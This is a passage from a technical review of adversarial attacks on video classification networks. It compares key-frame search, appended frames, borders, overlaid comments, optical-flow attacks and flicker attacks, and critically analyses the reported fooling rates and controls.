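where J(X̂) is the network's output for the altered video and ℓ<sub>adv</sub> is a cross-entropy loss that measures how far this output is from the true label y. Mu and colleagues set λ to 1.5 for their CNN+LSTM network and to 1.0 for the other two. The SSIM term is a penalty, so it sets no hard limit on the change. On I3D, with the first frame altered, raising λ from 0.8 to 1.5 cut the average distortion of successful attacks by more than a third and lowered the fooling rate only from 51.2% to 48.2%.

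The attack uses two algorithms. The inner one takes a fixed mask, builds the altered video from the current displacements and noise, computes the objective, and updates the displacements and noise with Adam. It repeats this up to a maximum number of steps. With the mask fixed, the objective has a gradient with respect to both the displacements and the noise.

The outer algorithm chooses the mask by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to decide which mask to try next. In each round, it proposes a mask, runs the inner algorithm on it, and records the mask and its final loss. After a set number of rounds, it returns the mask with the lowest loss, and the inner algorithm produces the final video. Mu and colleagues call this alternating optimisation, but the two searches are nested, since each proposed mask gets its own run of Adam.

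The rule for proposing a mask is *expected improvement*. If M⁺ is the best mask so far, the search tries the mask with the largest value of

$$\mathrm{EI}(M) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max\bigl(L(M^+) - L(M),\; 0\bigr)\bigr]$$

where L(M) is the loss that the model predicts for M, with some uncertainty. (Mu and colleagues print the difference the other way round, which would favour high losses, although their algorithm keeps the lowest.) Suppose the lowest loss so far is 1.0. The model predicts 0.9 for one frame, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 1.1 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If both predictions follow normal distributions, the expected improvement is 0.10 for the first frame and 0.15 for the second. The search tries the second frame, because the model knows so little about it that it might turn out much better.

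### What the search gains

Mu and colleagues attacked 200 UCF101 videos, cut to 40 frames each, with at most 100 iterations. They used three networks: a CNN+LSTM, I3D, and Inception-v3, an image network that classifies each frame separately. These are the fooling rates in percent for one altered frame, averaged over ten runs:

| Frame | Change | CNN+LSTM | Inception-v3 | I3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
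| First | Noise | 52.77 | 42.45 | 10.12 |
| First | Displacement | 55.27 | 63.91 | 29.99 |
| First | Both | 56.22 | 68.86 | 47.57 |
| Found by search | Both | 57.22 | 70.39 | 99.89 |

Searching for the key frame more than doubles the fooling rate on I3D, but the small gains on the other two models are within the reported margins of error. The search also more than doubled I3D's fooling rate on HMDB51, from 46.39% to 99.92%.

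The CNN+LSTM result fits the way a recurrent network carries changes forward. The search mostly picked frames near the start, so altering the first frame was close to the best choice. Altering the first four frames fooled this network on 92.99% of videos, and altering four frames chosen by the search fooled it on 93.51%.

The first frame is a poor point of comparison for I3D. In Hwang and colleagues' version of the network, frame 1 isn't one of the vulnerable positions. Mu and colleagues attacked a different I3D, adapted from DeepMind's release according to their code page, *DeepSAVA*, and found that its key frame varied from video to video. They did not test a random position or the best single position for all videos, so the gain of 52 percentage points reflects the disadvantage of altering frame 1, and only partly the benefit of searching each video separately.

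To check the search, they also attacked every frame in turn on 100 UCF101 videos:

| | CNN+LSTM | Inception-v3 | I3D | Seconds per video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 55.81% | 72.22% | 100% | 16.1 |
| Every frame in turn | 55.81% | 72.22% | 100% | 70.4 |

The fooling rates are identical. They aren't whole percentages, as shares of 100 videos should be, so Mu and colleagues probably left out some videos, such as those that the networks already mislabelled. The search didn't always find the best frame. In this test a higher loss means a stronger attack, and on CNN+LSTM the search's average loss was 0.21, against 0.27 for the exhaustive search. The exhaustive result also shows that, with these settings, no choice of frame could fool the CNN+LSTM on the remaining 44% of videos.

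Trying all 40 frames takes 1.76 seconds per frame, so 16.1 seconds allows about nine tries. Nine random tries would not reliably find the single best frame, but finding any weak frame may be enough. If ten of the 40 frames were weak, the same proportion as in Hwang and colleagues' I3D, nine random tries would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Mu and colleagues compared their search with simulated annealing and a genetic algorithm, which each took about 200 seconds, longer than trying every frame. They did not compare it with random tries, so it is unclear how much the statistical model contributes.

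A model of this kind should be more useful for choosing several frames, because trying all 91,390 sets of four frames at 1.76 seconds each would take about 45 hours per video. That also makes it harder to check the search against the true optimum, which Mu and colleagues did only for one frame.

### Frame choice or displacement?

In attacks on I3D that changed only the first frame, displacement fooled the network about three times as often as noise, and combining the two raised the rate to 47.57%. Searching for the key frame then raised it to 99.89%. Neither the paper, including its appendix, nor the thesis chapter where Mu repeats the comparison reports a test of noise alone on a frame found by the search, so it's unclear how much of the final rate depends on moving pixels.

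The closest test in the appendix gives each attack the same ℓ2,1 budget and up to 500 iterations instead of 100. At a budget of 0.1 on I3D, noise on the first frame reached 60%, the combined attack on the first frame reached 58.22%, and the combined attack with the search reached 91.25%. With more iterations, noise did as well as the combined attack on the same frame, so the gain came from choosing the frame. The search also cut the total time on I3D from 4,110 seconds to 1,484, because the attack succeeds quickly on a weak frame.

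So the low figure of 10.12% for noise is probably largely due to the 100-iteration cap. The noise figures in the first table also match the re-run of Wei and colleagues' ℓ2,1 attack almost exactly. If they come from that re-run, the noise and displacement attacks also differ in their penalty, which is the ℓ2,1 norm for noise and SSIM for displacement. All the attacks used an Adam learning rate of 0.01, but a step of that size in a colour value is not equivalent to one in a displacement. *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification* found that strong attacks on video networks need carefully tuned settings, especially the step size.

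Hwang and colleagues' results also suggest that the choice of frame matters more on I3D. Their attack, which only added noise to the weakest frame, fooled I3D on almost every video at all but the smallest budget. The network and dataset differ, but adding noise to a frame chosen by search would probably come close to DeepSAVA's rate on I3D as well. The case for displacement is stronger on Inception-v3, where moving pixels raised the fooling rate from 42.45% to 63.91% on the same frame and the search added almost nothing.

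Which attack looks stronger also depends on how the experiment limits the change. With an SSIM limit of 0.94 instead of an ℓ2,1 budget, adding noise to the first frame fooled I3D on only 12.9% of videos, against 66.2% for the combined attack on the same frame and 97.46% for the combined attack with the key-frame search. The noise attack minimises the ℓ2,1 norm, so it does not place its changes where they would lower SSIM least.

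## Appending frames and altering only some pixels

Most of the attacks described so far change the original footage. In *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack*, released in 2019 and published in 2021, Zhikai Chen, Lingxi Xie and three co-authors leave it unchanged and perturb only the black "thanks for watching" frames they add. They assume that viewers expect a closing card and won't look at it closely.

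*Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms* (2017) reports that inserting one image per second into a video was enough to make the labels from Google's labelling service describe only that image. Chen and Xie's group instead optimise what they insert.

### The objective and its variants

Let D be the closing frames before any perturbation. The attack looks for the E that minimises

$$\lambda\|E\|_\infty - \ell\bigl(y,\,J([X,\;D+E])\bigr)$$

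where [X, D + E] is the original clip followed by the perturbed closing frames, J is the network's output and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. The penalty counts only the difference between the clean closing card and the perturbed one. The card itself, a far bigger change to the video, costs the attacker nothing.

Three variants change the loss or add to it. The first replaces the loss on one video with a weighted sum over many, which gives a universal perturbation. The second sums over several networks for one video, in the hope that the result also fools a network outside the set. The third is for an attacker who expects a detector that compares the features of neighbouring frames. It adds

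$$\lambda_l\,\bigl\|\phi_l(D_s) - \phi_l(D+E)\bigr\|$$

where φ<sub>l</sub> gives the features at layer l of an image network and D<sub>s</sub> is a set of frames drawn at random from the original video. In a test on a 3D ResNet, a weight λ<sub>l</sub> of 0.01 brought the closing frames' features nearly as close to the original frames as those are to each other. Raising the weight gradually lowered the fooling rate. The paper reports no actual detector, and one that looked for black frames with text would not need features at all.

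### Results on six networks

The experiments used 500 correctly classified videos and six networks. Each clip had 24 original frames, two closing frames and two more original frames to bring the length to 28. The baseline perturbs the original frames. These are the UCF101 results, with clean accuracy by network from the 2021 supplement:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Fooling rate, original frames | Fooling rate, closing frames | Mean change, original frames | Mean change, closing frames |
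|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D-ResNet | 57.7% | 100% | 100% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| I3D-Inception | 94.9% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| CNN+LSTM | 34.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| C3D | 50.9% | 99.5% | 97.3% | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| ResNet3D | 83.7% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| P3D | 58.8% | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.02 |

P3D splits its 3D filters into a spatial and a temporal part, much as R(2+1)D does. The fooling rates are nearly equal, but the closing frames need only about a tenth to a half as much change. Only the ratios between the columns are safe to use, because the pixel scale is unclear. Universal perturbations in the same paper reach a mean of 1.75, which would ruin the card on a scale from 0 to 1, while perturbations of the lettering alone average 0.001, which seems far too faint to have an effect on a scale from 0 to 255.

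Results differed between networks on the harder tests. A single universal perturbation of the closing frames fooled P3D on 98.4% of UCF101 videos, against 20.7% for the baseline, and ResNet3D on 96.6%, against 45.2%. But it was also larger than the baseline perturbation in nine of the twelve comparisons across the two datasets, so part of the gain may come from size. The clearest gain was for P3D on HMDB51, where the fooling rate rose from 46.9% to 97.4% with almost the same mean change (0.15 against 0.16). The CNN+LSTM's fooling rate on HMDB51 fell from 69.6% to 45.7%. The optimiser's iteration limit was ten times "the number of testing videos", which suggests that the perturbations may have been optimised on the same videos used to test them.

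For transfer, the attack optimised on five networks and tested on the sixth:

| Network left out (UCF101) | Original frames | Closing frames |
|---|---|---|
| CNN+LSTM | 35.7% | 77.6% |
| P3D | 15.4% | 59.0% |
| I3D-ResNet | 0% | 39.5% |
| C3D | 0% | 20.8% |
| ResNet3D | 0% | 6.4% |
| I3D-Inception | 0% | 2.0% |

Closing frames transfer better in every row, though a fooling rate of 2% or 6% is of little use to an attacker.

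The attack can also work when it alters only part of the closing frame. The fooling rate fell slowly as a square mask shrank from the whole frame to half of it, then dropped sharply when the mask covered 20%. When the attack could alter only the lettering, which covers 16% of the standard card, it fooled P3D on 91.4% of videos and the CNN+LSTM on 88.6%, but ResNet3D on only 14.3% and I3D-Inception on 1.5%.

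I3D-Inception has the highest clean accuracy on UCF101 of the six models and is the only one that started from a published, pretrained I3D. The basic attack succeeded against it as it did against the others, but closing frames fooled it least often in the transfer and lettering tests. In targeted attacks on UCF101, closing frames produced the chosen label for 27.4% of its videos, compared with 84.6% for perturbed original frames.

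### Do closing frames push videos towards the boundary?

The 2019 paper argues that small perturbations are enough because adding the same frames to the end of every video makes the videos less distinctive. In this account, each video starts closer to the boundary between two classes, so a smaller change can move it across. The paper supports this explanation with a schematic drawing, not a measurement. The abstract of the 2021 version doesn't mention the boundary and argues instead that people perceive the altered video as close to the original.

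Simple arithmetic suggests a much smaller effect than the reported 42% to 90% reductions in perturbation. In a network that averages over frames, two blank frames out of 28 that favour no class would lower the correct class's lead by 2/28, or 7%. In a linear model, the perturbation could then shrink by about 7%. Closing frames that favoured a wrong class could allow a larger reduction, but they should also lower accuracy.

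Unperturbed closing frames seem not to change the predicted class on their own. The supplement to the 2021 version lists accuracy and fooling rate with the frames inserted at six positions. For five networks, accuracy at every position matches the accuracy on clean videos to the decimal, and for the CNN+LSTM it stays between 31.5% and 35.6%. If those figures describe videos with unperturbed closing frames, the frames changed the predicted class of hardly any video. If they are the clean accuracies repeated, nobody measured the effect. Recording the gap between the top two class scores before and after adding the unperturbed frames would show whether they have an effect.

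In the supplement, the attack fooled the CNN+LSTM on 100% of videos at all six positions, so the results do not show that a recurrent network is most vulnerable at the end of the clip. These identical rates could still hide differences in how difficult the attack was at each position.

Low clean accuracy doesn't explain the small perturbations, at least not alone. A CNN+LSTM that labels only 34.5% of videos correctly probably gets many of those right by a small margin. But the perturbations were about as small on HMDB51, where the same six designs scored between 91.6% and 99.9%. They measured 0.02 for the CNN+LSTM, 0.16 for C3D and 0.06 for I3D-ResNet. The HMDB51 accuracies are strangely high, though. Carreira and Zisserman's best network reached only about 80% on that dataset, even after pretraining on Kinetics. The 2019 paper split the videos at random, nine to one, which could put clips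 from the same film in both the training set and the test set.

Universal perturbations might do well on closing frames because the background under the perturbation is identical in every video, so a per-frame CNN computes exactly the same features for the altered frames each time. A perturbation added to original footage has to work on a different picture in each video.

The paper includes no viewing test, so its claim that nobody would notice the card rests on the card looking ordinary. The networks read only the first 28 frames, so at UCF101's frame rate the "closing" frames appear after about a second of footage and last 80 milliseconds, which makes them a flash rather than a closing card. A card that stayed up for seconds at the real end of a seven-second video would fall outside the frames the network reads, unless the network sampled from the whole video.

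### Borders, rectangles and scattered pixels

Another way to keep the footage intact is to put a border around it. In *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification*, Żołna, Zając and colleagues (2018) considered someone who wants to upload banned material past a filter without spoiling the picture. They trained a single border to lower the probability of the correct class. It is the same on every frame of every video, so it doesn't flicker.

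The target was a 3D ResNeXt-101 that reads 16 frames of 112×112 pixels and labels 85.95% of UCF101 clips correctly. The last column gives the border's share of the enlarged frame:

| Border width | Trained border | Random border | Black border | Share of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 65.77% | 82.57% | 84.94% | 3.5% |
| 2 pixels | 22.12% | 80.53% | 84.73% | 6.8% |
| 3 pixels | 9.45% | 81.11% | 84.75% | 9.9% |
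| 4 pixels | 2.05% | 79.74% | 84.59% | 12.9% |

This is one of the better-documented attacks because its evaluation includes controls. A random border lowers accuracy by a few points and a black one barely changes it, so most of the damage comes from the optimised pattern. A border four pixels wide has only 5,568 values to optimise, compared with about 600,000 in the clip.

Resizing weakens the border attack. On still images, a one-pixel border cut accuracy from 76.13% to 10.53%, but shrinking the framed image back to its original size raised accuracy to 56.12%. With a four-pixel border, accuracy was close to 1% even after resizing. Żołna and colleagues did not test resizing on video, where a site that rescales uploads would be the obvious obstacle.

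*Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (Lo and Patel, 2020) gives evidence on how much the shape of the altered area matters. It reports four white-box attacks on another 3D ResNeXt-101, which takes 40 frames of 112×112 pixels from each UCF101 video. The attacker computes a new perturbation for each video, and in three of the four attacks the altered pixels can take any value.

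| Pixels altered in each frame | Share of the frame | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 89.0% |
| All, by at most 4 out of 255 | 100% | 3.3% |
| Border 10 pixels wide | 33% | 1.6% |
| 30×30 rectangle at a random place | 7.2% | 0.5% |
| 100 random pixels | 0.8% | 8.4% |

Changing 100 blindly chosen pixels in each frame lowers accuracy nearly as much as a faint change to all 12,544. This is less surprising under Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, in which the effect depends on the total change. If pixel values are spread evenly, a pixel can move by about 128 on average before reaching the end of its range, so 100 pixels allow a total change of roughly 12,800 per colour channel. The faint change allows 50,000 and the rectangle 115,000, and the accuracies fall in that order. The border does not fit this pattern, as it allows over 500,000 but has a weaker effect than the rectangle.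 Pixels at the edge may simply have less influence on the output.

Training on attacked videos helps mainly against attacks of the same kind. Lo and Patel trained a network on faint changes to every pixel, and it kept 67.1% accuracy against the scattered-pixel attack but only 0.6% against the border attack. A network trained on rectangle attacks kept 17.6% against the scattered-pixel attack and 54.0% against the border attack.

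### Salient regions and drifting comments

An attacker without access to a network's gradients has to estimate them by querying the network, and altering fewer pixels leaves fewer directions to try. The black-box attack by Zhipeng Wei and colleagues therefore selects key frames and alters only the most salient region of each, usually the foreground. Shrinking that region from the whole frame to 20% of it cut the median number of queries against C3D from 16,085 to 8,770. The average change over the whole video fell from 3.69 to 1.59, but the average change inside the region rose from 3.97 to 8.72, and the fooling rate fell from 100% to 90% on the 30 videos used for tuning.

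With a 60% mask, the untargeted attack needed 27% to 32% fewer queries than one that altered everything, depending on the network and dataset. With key frames alone, it needed anywhere from 18% fewer queries to 19% more, so most of the benefit came from the spatial mask. For targeted attacks, the mask saved less and the changes inside it grew much larger, probably because the foreground of the original video has little to do with the target action. *Reinforcement Learning Based Sparse Black-box Adversarial Attack on Video Recognition Models* addresses this by adding the salient regions of a video from the target class to the mask. AstFocus, a later attack (2023) listed in *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), also targets critical frames and regions together.

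*Attacking Video Recognition Models with Bullet-Screen Comments* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) uses ordinary-looking material, as the closing card does. On some video sites, viewers' comments drift across the picture from right to left. The attack generates a caption for the first frame, overlays it four times, and trains an agent to choose each comment's position and transparency, without needing gradients. On UCF101 it fooled C3D on 90.1% of videos, a CNN+LSTM on 99.5% and the Slow pathway of SlowFast on 96.5%, while covering 5.5% to 7.5% of the picture.

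Random placement reached 68.8%, 97.4% and 89.6% when given as many tries as the agent had queries. For the last two networks, then, almost any comments work if the attacker can try a thousand or more arrangements. This suggests that the attack succeeds more because partial covering easily disrupts these networks than because the search is clever. Attacks on video-language models have since returned to fixed patches. According to *VidDoS* (2026), frame subsampling and pooling in these models dilute faint noise.

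### Attacks through optical flow

Some action recognition systems are two-stream networks, with one CNN for the frames and another for optical flow, the estimated displacement of each pixel from one frame to the next. The attacker alters the frames, but the second CNN receives only the flow computed from them, and traditional flow algorithms don't readily yield gradients.

Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers*, got around this with FlowNet2, a CNN that estimates flow and has gradients like any other network. Let F<sub>n</sub> be the flow from frame x<sub>n</sub> to frame x<sub>n+1</sub>. A frame in the middle of the clip appears in two flow fields, so its gradient has two terms:

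$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_n} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial F_{n-1}}\frac{\partial F_{n-1}}{\partial x_n} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial F_n}\frac{\partial F_n}{\partial x_n}$$

Each flow field is computed from two consecutive frames, so altering one frame can disturb two of the ten flow fields that the classifier reads from an 11-frame clip, or one if the altered frame is the first or last.

The simplest version takes one gradient-sign step on all 11 frames. The sparse versions rank frames by the average size of their gradient, alter the top one, check the label, and go on to the next frame if the label hasn't changed. One computes the gradient once, and the other recomputes it after every failure. The table gives accuracy on UCF101 clips, which is 74.01% before the attack. The budgets appear to be on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.005 is a little over one of the 255 steps in pixel value.

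| Budget ε | All 11 frames | Frame by frame, one gradient | Frame by frame, new gradients | Mean frames altered, new gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 25.74% | 25.25% | 3.80% | 2.94 |
| 0.015 | 23.63% | 22.08% | 0.78% | 2.37 |
| 0.035 | 12.90% | 11.08% | 0.08% | 2.07 |

Altering two or three frames worked slightly better than altering all of them with the same gradient. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that noise that appears in one frame and vanishes in the next may itself disturb the optical flow. The much larger gain from new gradients is harder to attribute to sparsity, because they did not run a repeated attack on all 11 frames for comparison.

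Over 40% of the successful attacks with new gradients altered only one frame. The attack also works on whole videos, where the label comes from averaging the predictions for many clips. It perturbs the clips in order until the video's label changes, and at ε = 0.005 it cut accuracy from 80.96% to 3.91%. These results cover only the motion stream. Inkawhich and colleagues argue that fooling that stream compromises the whole classifier, but they did not test the two streams together.

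The attack depends heavily on FlowNet2. Against classifiers that used traditional flow algorithms, the same perturbations at ε = 0.005 lowered accuracy only from 69.61% to 62.49% with TV-L1 and from 68.94% to 65.48% with Farneback. At ε = 0.035, accuracy fell to about 24% and 25%, respectively, but the noise was easier to see.

Later work suggests that an optical flow estimator's design affects its robustness to attack. *Attacking Optical Flow* (2019) found that small patches badly disrupt encoder-decoder networks, while classical algorithms and networks that use a pyramid of image scales are less affected. According to *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (2021), minor architectural changes are enough to avoid the patch attacks, but an attacker who can alter the whole image can still make a network output any flow field.

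## Flicker attacks: one colour offset per frame

Pony and colleagues add the same red, green and blue offsets to every pixel in a frame, whereas the attacks described so far change pixels by different amounts. The offsets vary from frame to frame, so the lighting appears to flicker. Pony and colleagues released the attack as a preprint in 2020 and presented it at CVPR in 2021.

In time, this is the reverse of a sparse attack, since every frame changes and the temporal sparsity is 0%. Yet the attacker has very few values to choose. The altered clip is

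$$\hat x_t(h,v,c) = x_t(h,v,c) + \delta_{t,c}$$

where δ<sub>t,c</sub> is the offset for frame t and colour channel c. A clip of T frames has 3T offsets, whatever its resolution. That makes 270 for the 90-frame I3D that Pony and colleagues attacked, compared with 13.5 million values for noise on every pixel.

### What a uniform offset can do

In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, noise can match the sign of every weight, but a uniform offset has the same sign at every pixel. Suppose the 50,176 weights for one colour channel of a 224×224 frame have size m and random signs. Changing each pixel by ε then shifts the output by 50,176εm if the change is noise matched to the weights, but typically by only √50,176 × εm, or 224εm, if it is a uniform offset. Neighbouring pixels in a real network probably have related weights, so the gap should be smaller, but a uniform offset can never do better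 than the best noise of the same size.

Flicker attacks combine the effects of small changes in many frames. On single videos, they fooled I3D with a mean change of 1.0% of the pixel range (about 2.6 on the 0–255 scale) per frame over 90 frames, or about 230 in total per pixel position and channel. The total was at most 2 for Hwang and colleagues' one-frame noise, which fooled a different version of I3D on 83% of videos.

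### The objective and the margin loss

For N videos X<sub>n</sub> with true labels y<sub>n</sub>, the attack minimises

$$\lambda\bigl(\beta_1 D_1(\delta) + \beta_2 D_2(\delta)\bigr) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell\bigl(F(X_n+\delta),\,y_n\bigr)$$

where F(X) is the network's list of class probabilities, D<sub>1</sub> penalises the size of the offsets and D<sub>2</sub> penalises their changes over time. With N = 1, the result is a flicker for one video. With many videos, it is a universal pattern. The attack also clips the altered pixels to the valid range, so an area that is already pure white can't get brighter.

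The loss ℓ compares the probability of the true class, p<sub>y</sub>, with that of the strongest wrong class:

$$\ell_m = p_y - \max_{i\neq y} p_i + m, \qquad \ell = \max\left(0,\;\min\left(\frac{\ell_m^2}{m},\;\ell_m\right)\right)$$

The margin m is the lead that the attacker wants the wrong class to have. With m = 0.05, the value Pony and colleagues give for their worked example, the loss behaves like this:

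| State of the prediction | ℓ<sub>m</sub> | Loss ℓ |
|---|---|---|
| True class ahead by 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Tie | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Wrong class ahead by 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.0125 |
| Wrong class ahead by 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Wrong class ahead by 0.05 or more | 0 or less | 0 |

Once the wrong class leads by 0.05, the loss is zero and only the penalties act on the offsets, shrinking them. Wei and colleagues' loss, −log(1 − p<sub>y</sub>), never reaches zero, so it keeps affecting the perturbation after the label has changed.

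Pony and colleagues found that an abrupt switch between success and failure kept the optimiser from converging. The squared part addresses this by letting the loss fade out as the wrong class's lead approaches m. The slope of ℓ still jumps from 1 to 2 at a tie, and falls below 1 only when the wrong class leads by more than 0.025.

In their plot of one attack, the offsets grow for about 40 steps, until the top class changes. They keep growing briefly because of Adam's momentum, then decline. By step 600 the wrong class leads by exactly the margin. The final flicker is therefore about as faint as it can be while still changing the label, so the wrong label wins only narrowly.

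### Thickness and roughness

Pony and colleagues call the size of the offsets *thickness* and their change over time *roughness*. The penalties are

$$D_1 = \frac{1}{3T}\sum_{t,c}\delta_{t,c}^2$$

$$D_2 = \frac{1}{3T}\sum_{t,c}\Bigl[(\delta_{t+1,c}-\delta_{t,c})^2 + (\delta_{t+1,c}-2\delta_{t,c}+\delta_{t-1,c})^2\Bigr]$$

D<sub>1</sub> is a squared ℓ2 norm, which never pushes a frame's offset to exactly zero, so it suits an attack that covers the whole clip. The first square in D<sub>2</sub> measures the change in offset from one frame to the next, which viewers see as flicker. The second measures how much that change varies, so it penalises isolated spikes. The frames loop, with frame 1 following frame T, so a light can repeat the pattern without a jump.

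A wave makes the effect of D<sub>2</sub> easy to calculate. If the offsets rise and fall smoothly with a cycle of P frames, then

$$\frac{D_2}{D_1} = 4s + 16s^2, \qquad s = \sin^2\left(\frac{\pi}{P}\right)$$

| Cycle length in frames | D<sub>2</sub> / D<sub>1</sub> |
|---|---|
| 2 (the offset reverses every frame) | 20 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 0.18 |
| 90 | 0.005 |

With the equal weights that Pony and colleagues used by default, roughness dominates when the colour offset cycles in fewer than about eight frames and hardly matters when it drifts slowly. A constant tint has no roughness.

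The scores they report are simpler than the penalties. Thickness is the mean absolute offset, and roughness is the mean absolute difference between consecutive offsets, both as percentages of the pixel range. To show the trade-off, they attacked a "juggling balls" video twice, each time with only one of the penalties. They chose a hard-to-attack video so that the offsets would be large enough to see.

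| Video | Penalty used | Thickness | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juggling balls | Thickness only | 2.97% | 4.84% |
| Juggling balls | Roughness only | 7.45% | 2.20% |
| Second example | Thickness only | 0.87% | 1.24% |
| Second example | Roughness only | 1.66% | 0.60% |

Both attacks on the juggling video changed the label. Pony and colleagues judge the smoother one less noticeable, although its offsets are two and a half times as large, at about 19 steps on the 0–255 scale versus 7.6. This is their own impression of the videos, and other researchers later ran a viewing test and found flicker easy to spot. In one version of the abstract, Pony and colleagues call the perturbation "practically unnoticeable", but in the conference version they say only that it may be unnoticeable in some cases.

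I3D may respond more to colour changes between frames than to a steady tint. When the loss penalises only thickness, the juggling offsets change between frames by 1.63 times their own average size. Independent offsets drawn from a normal distribution would give 1.41, and the maximum is 2, so the optimised pattern tends to reverse direction from one frame to the next. When the loss penalises only roughness, a constant tint would incur no penalty, yet the optimiser settled on a pattern that still varies. This is probably because a steady tint wasn't enough to change the label.

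### From one video to all videos

Besides the videos that the network misclassified, Pony and colleagues left out what they call "overfitted entries", without defining them. These are their untargeted results:

| Pattern made for | Network | Fooling rate | Thickness | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One video | I3D | 100% | 1.0% | 0.83% |
| One video | R(2+1)D | 93.0% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| One class | I3D | 90.2% | 13.0% | 10.6% |
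| All videos | I3D | 93.0% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| All videos | R3D | 90.3% | 17.8% | 25.5% |
| All videos | R(2+1)D | 79.0% | 18.1% | 21.0% |
| All videos | MC3 | 77.1% | 18.3% | 24.5% |

R3D, MC3 and R(2+1)D come from the same paper by Tran and colleagues. R3D is a plain 3D network, and MC3 uses 3D convolutions only in its early layers. All three have 18 layers and read 16 frames, so the attacker has only 48 offsets to set.

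The mean offset is 2.6 on the 0–255 scale for a pattern made for one video, and about 40 for a pattern made for all videos. Most of that increase already occurs when one pattern has to work on a whole class. Pony and colleagues tested class patterns on 100 of the 400 Kinetics classes, and the success rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 11.7 percentage points.

I3D's universal pattern was computed on about 20,000 validation videos and tested on 5,000 others. The pattern has only 270 values, which leaves the optimiser little room to memorise particular clips, so it is unsurprising that the pattern also works on new videos once the offsets are large enough. Training with random time shifts, so that the pattern need not line up with the start of the clip, lowered the attack's success rate to 83.1%.

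Hwang and colleagues got weaker results when they re-ran the attack for their paper on frame shuffling. Of 1,900 Kinetics videos that all four of their networks labelled correctly, the flicker fooled a 32-frame I3D on 70.7%, ir-CSN on 68.1%, SlowFast on 63.9% and X3D, a compact 3D network that reads 16 frames, on 63.3%. They don't report the flicker's settings, so the reason for the gap is unclear. Shorter clips have fewer offsets, but that alone can't explain the gap, because Pony and colleagues fooled R(2+1)D on 93.0% of videos with 48 offsets.

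The same experiments include two defences designed for images. *Randomized smoothing* adds random noise before classification, and *denoised smoothing* then removes noise with a trained network. I3D's accuracy under each attack was:

| Attack on I3D | No defence | Randomized smoothing | Denoised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated gradient-sign noise on all frames | 0.3% | 44.4% | 60.1% |
| Flicker | 29.3% | 34.8% | 36.8% |

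Both defences recover much of the accuracy lost to pixel noise but little of the accuracy lost to flicker. A denoiser removes irregular detail within a frame, and a uniform tint adds none.

### How much is plain disturbance

A large enough flicker might upset a network whatever its pattern. To find out, Pony and colleagues compared their universal patterns with random ones over the same range of values. They drew offsets evenly between the smallest and largest optimised values, drew only those two extremes, or shuffled the optimised offsets across frames and colours. The limit in this table is the largest offset allowed, as a share of the pixel range:

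| Limit | Even random | Extremes only | Shuffled | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.4% | 12.2% | 11.9% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 14.2% | 23.6% | 22.9% | 58.4% |
| 15% | 20.3% | 34.2% | 29.3% | 78.1% |
| 20% | 32.1% | 48.0% | 42.0% | 93.0% |

*Fooling rates on I3D.*

At the 20% limit, where an offset can reach 51 on the 0–255 scale, random flicker fools I3D about half as often as the optimised pattern, so part of the optimised pattern's 93.0% fooling rate comes from strong coloured flicker of any kind. The shuffled pattern is the closest control, because it has the same values as the optimised one in a different order. Its fooling rate is 51 percentage points lower, so the order of the offsets also matters. At the 5% limit, where the flicker is fainter, even the optimised pattern fools I3D on only about a quarter of videos.

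Random flicker is also the right baseline for transfer. Pony and colleagues added each universal pattern to the inputs of the other two 16-frame networks. I3D could not take part because its clips are longer. The rates at the 20% limit are:

| Network attacked | Pattern from R(2+1)D | Pattern from R3D | Pattern from MC3 | Best random flicker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R(2+1)D | 79.0% | 58.5% | 55.8% | 42.0% |
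| R3D | 74.6% | 90.3% | 70.4% | 57.6% |
| MC3 | 59.2% | 60.7% | 77.1% | 47.1% |

A pattern made for another network beats the best random flicker by 12 to 17 percentage points, while one made for the network itself beats it by 30 to 37. So the patterns transfer, but less than one would expect from the raw figure of 74.6%, and only between three networks with similar layers and the same training data. At the 5% limit, the R(2+1)D pattern fooled MC3 on 18.4% of videos and the best random flicker fooled it on 17.4%, which is no real difference.

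### Flicker in one frame

A flicker attack limited to one frame has only three values to choose, one for each colour channel. Mu and colleagues built this attack as a baseline for DeepSAVA. They altered the first frame, under the same conditions as in their re-run of Wei and colleagues' noise attack.

| Network | UCF101, noise | UCF101, flicker | HMDB51, noise | HMDB51, flicker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
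| CNN+LSTM | 52.77% | 48.48% | 95.2% | 91.94% |
| Inception-v3 | 42.25% | 21.73% | 45.82% | 27.55% |
| I3D | 10.12% | 1.15% | 5.74% | 0% |

One tinted frame fooled I3D on about two UCF101 videos in 200. Mu and colleagues don't analyse the failure, but the attack's design explains most of it. A single colour offset can't match the signs of individual weights, and with only one frame tinted, no other frames can add to its effect or form a pattern over time. The shuffled control shows how much that pattern contributes. The first frame is also a poor choice to attack in I3D, as the gain from DeepSAVA's key-frame search showed. Tinting one of I3D's key frames instead might work somewhat better, but nobody has reported trying it.

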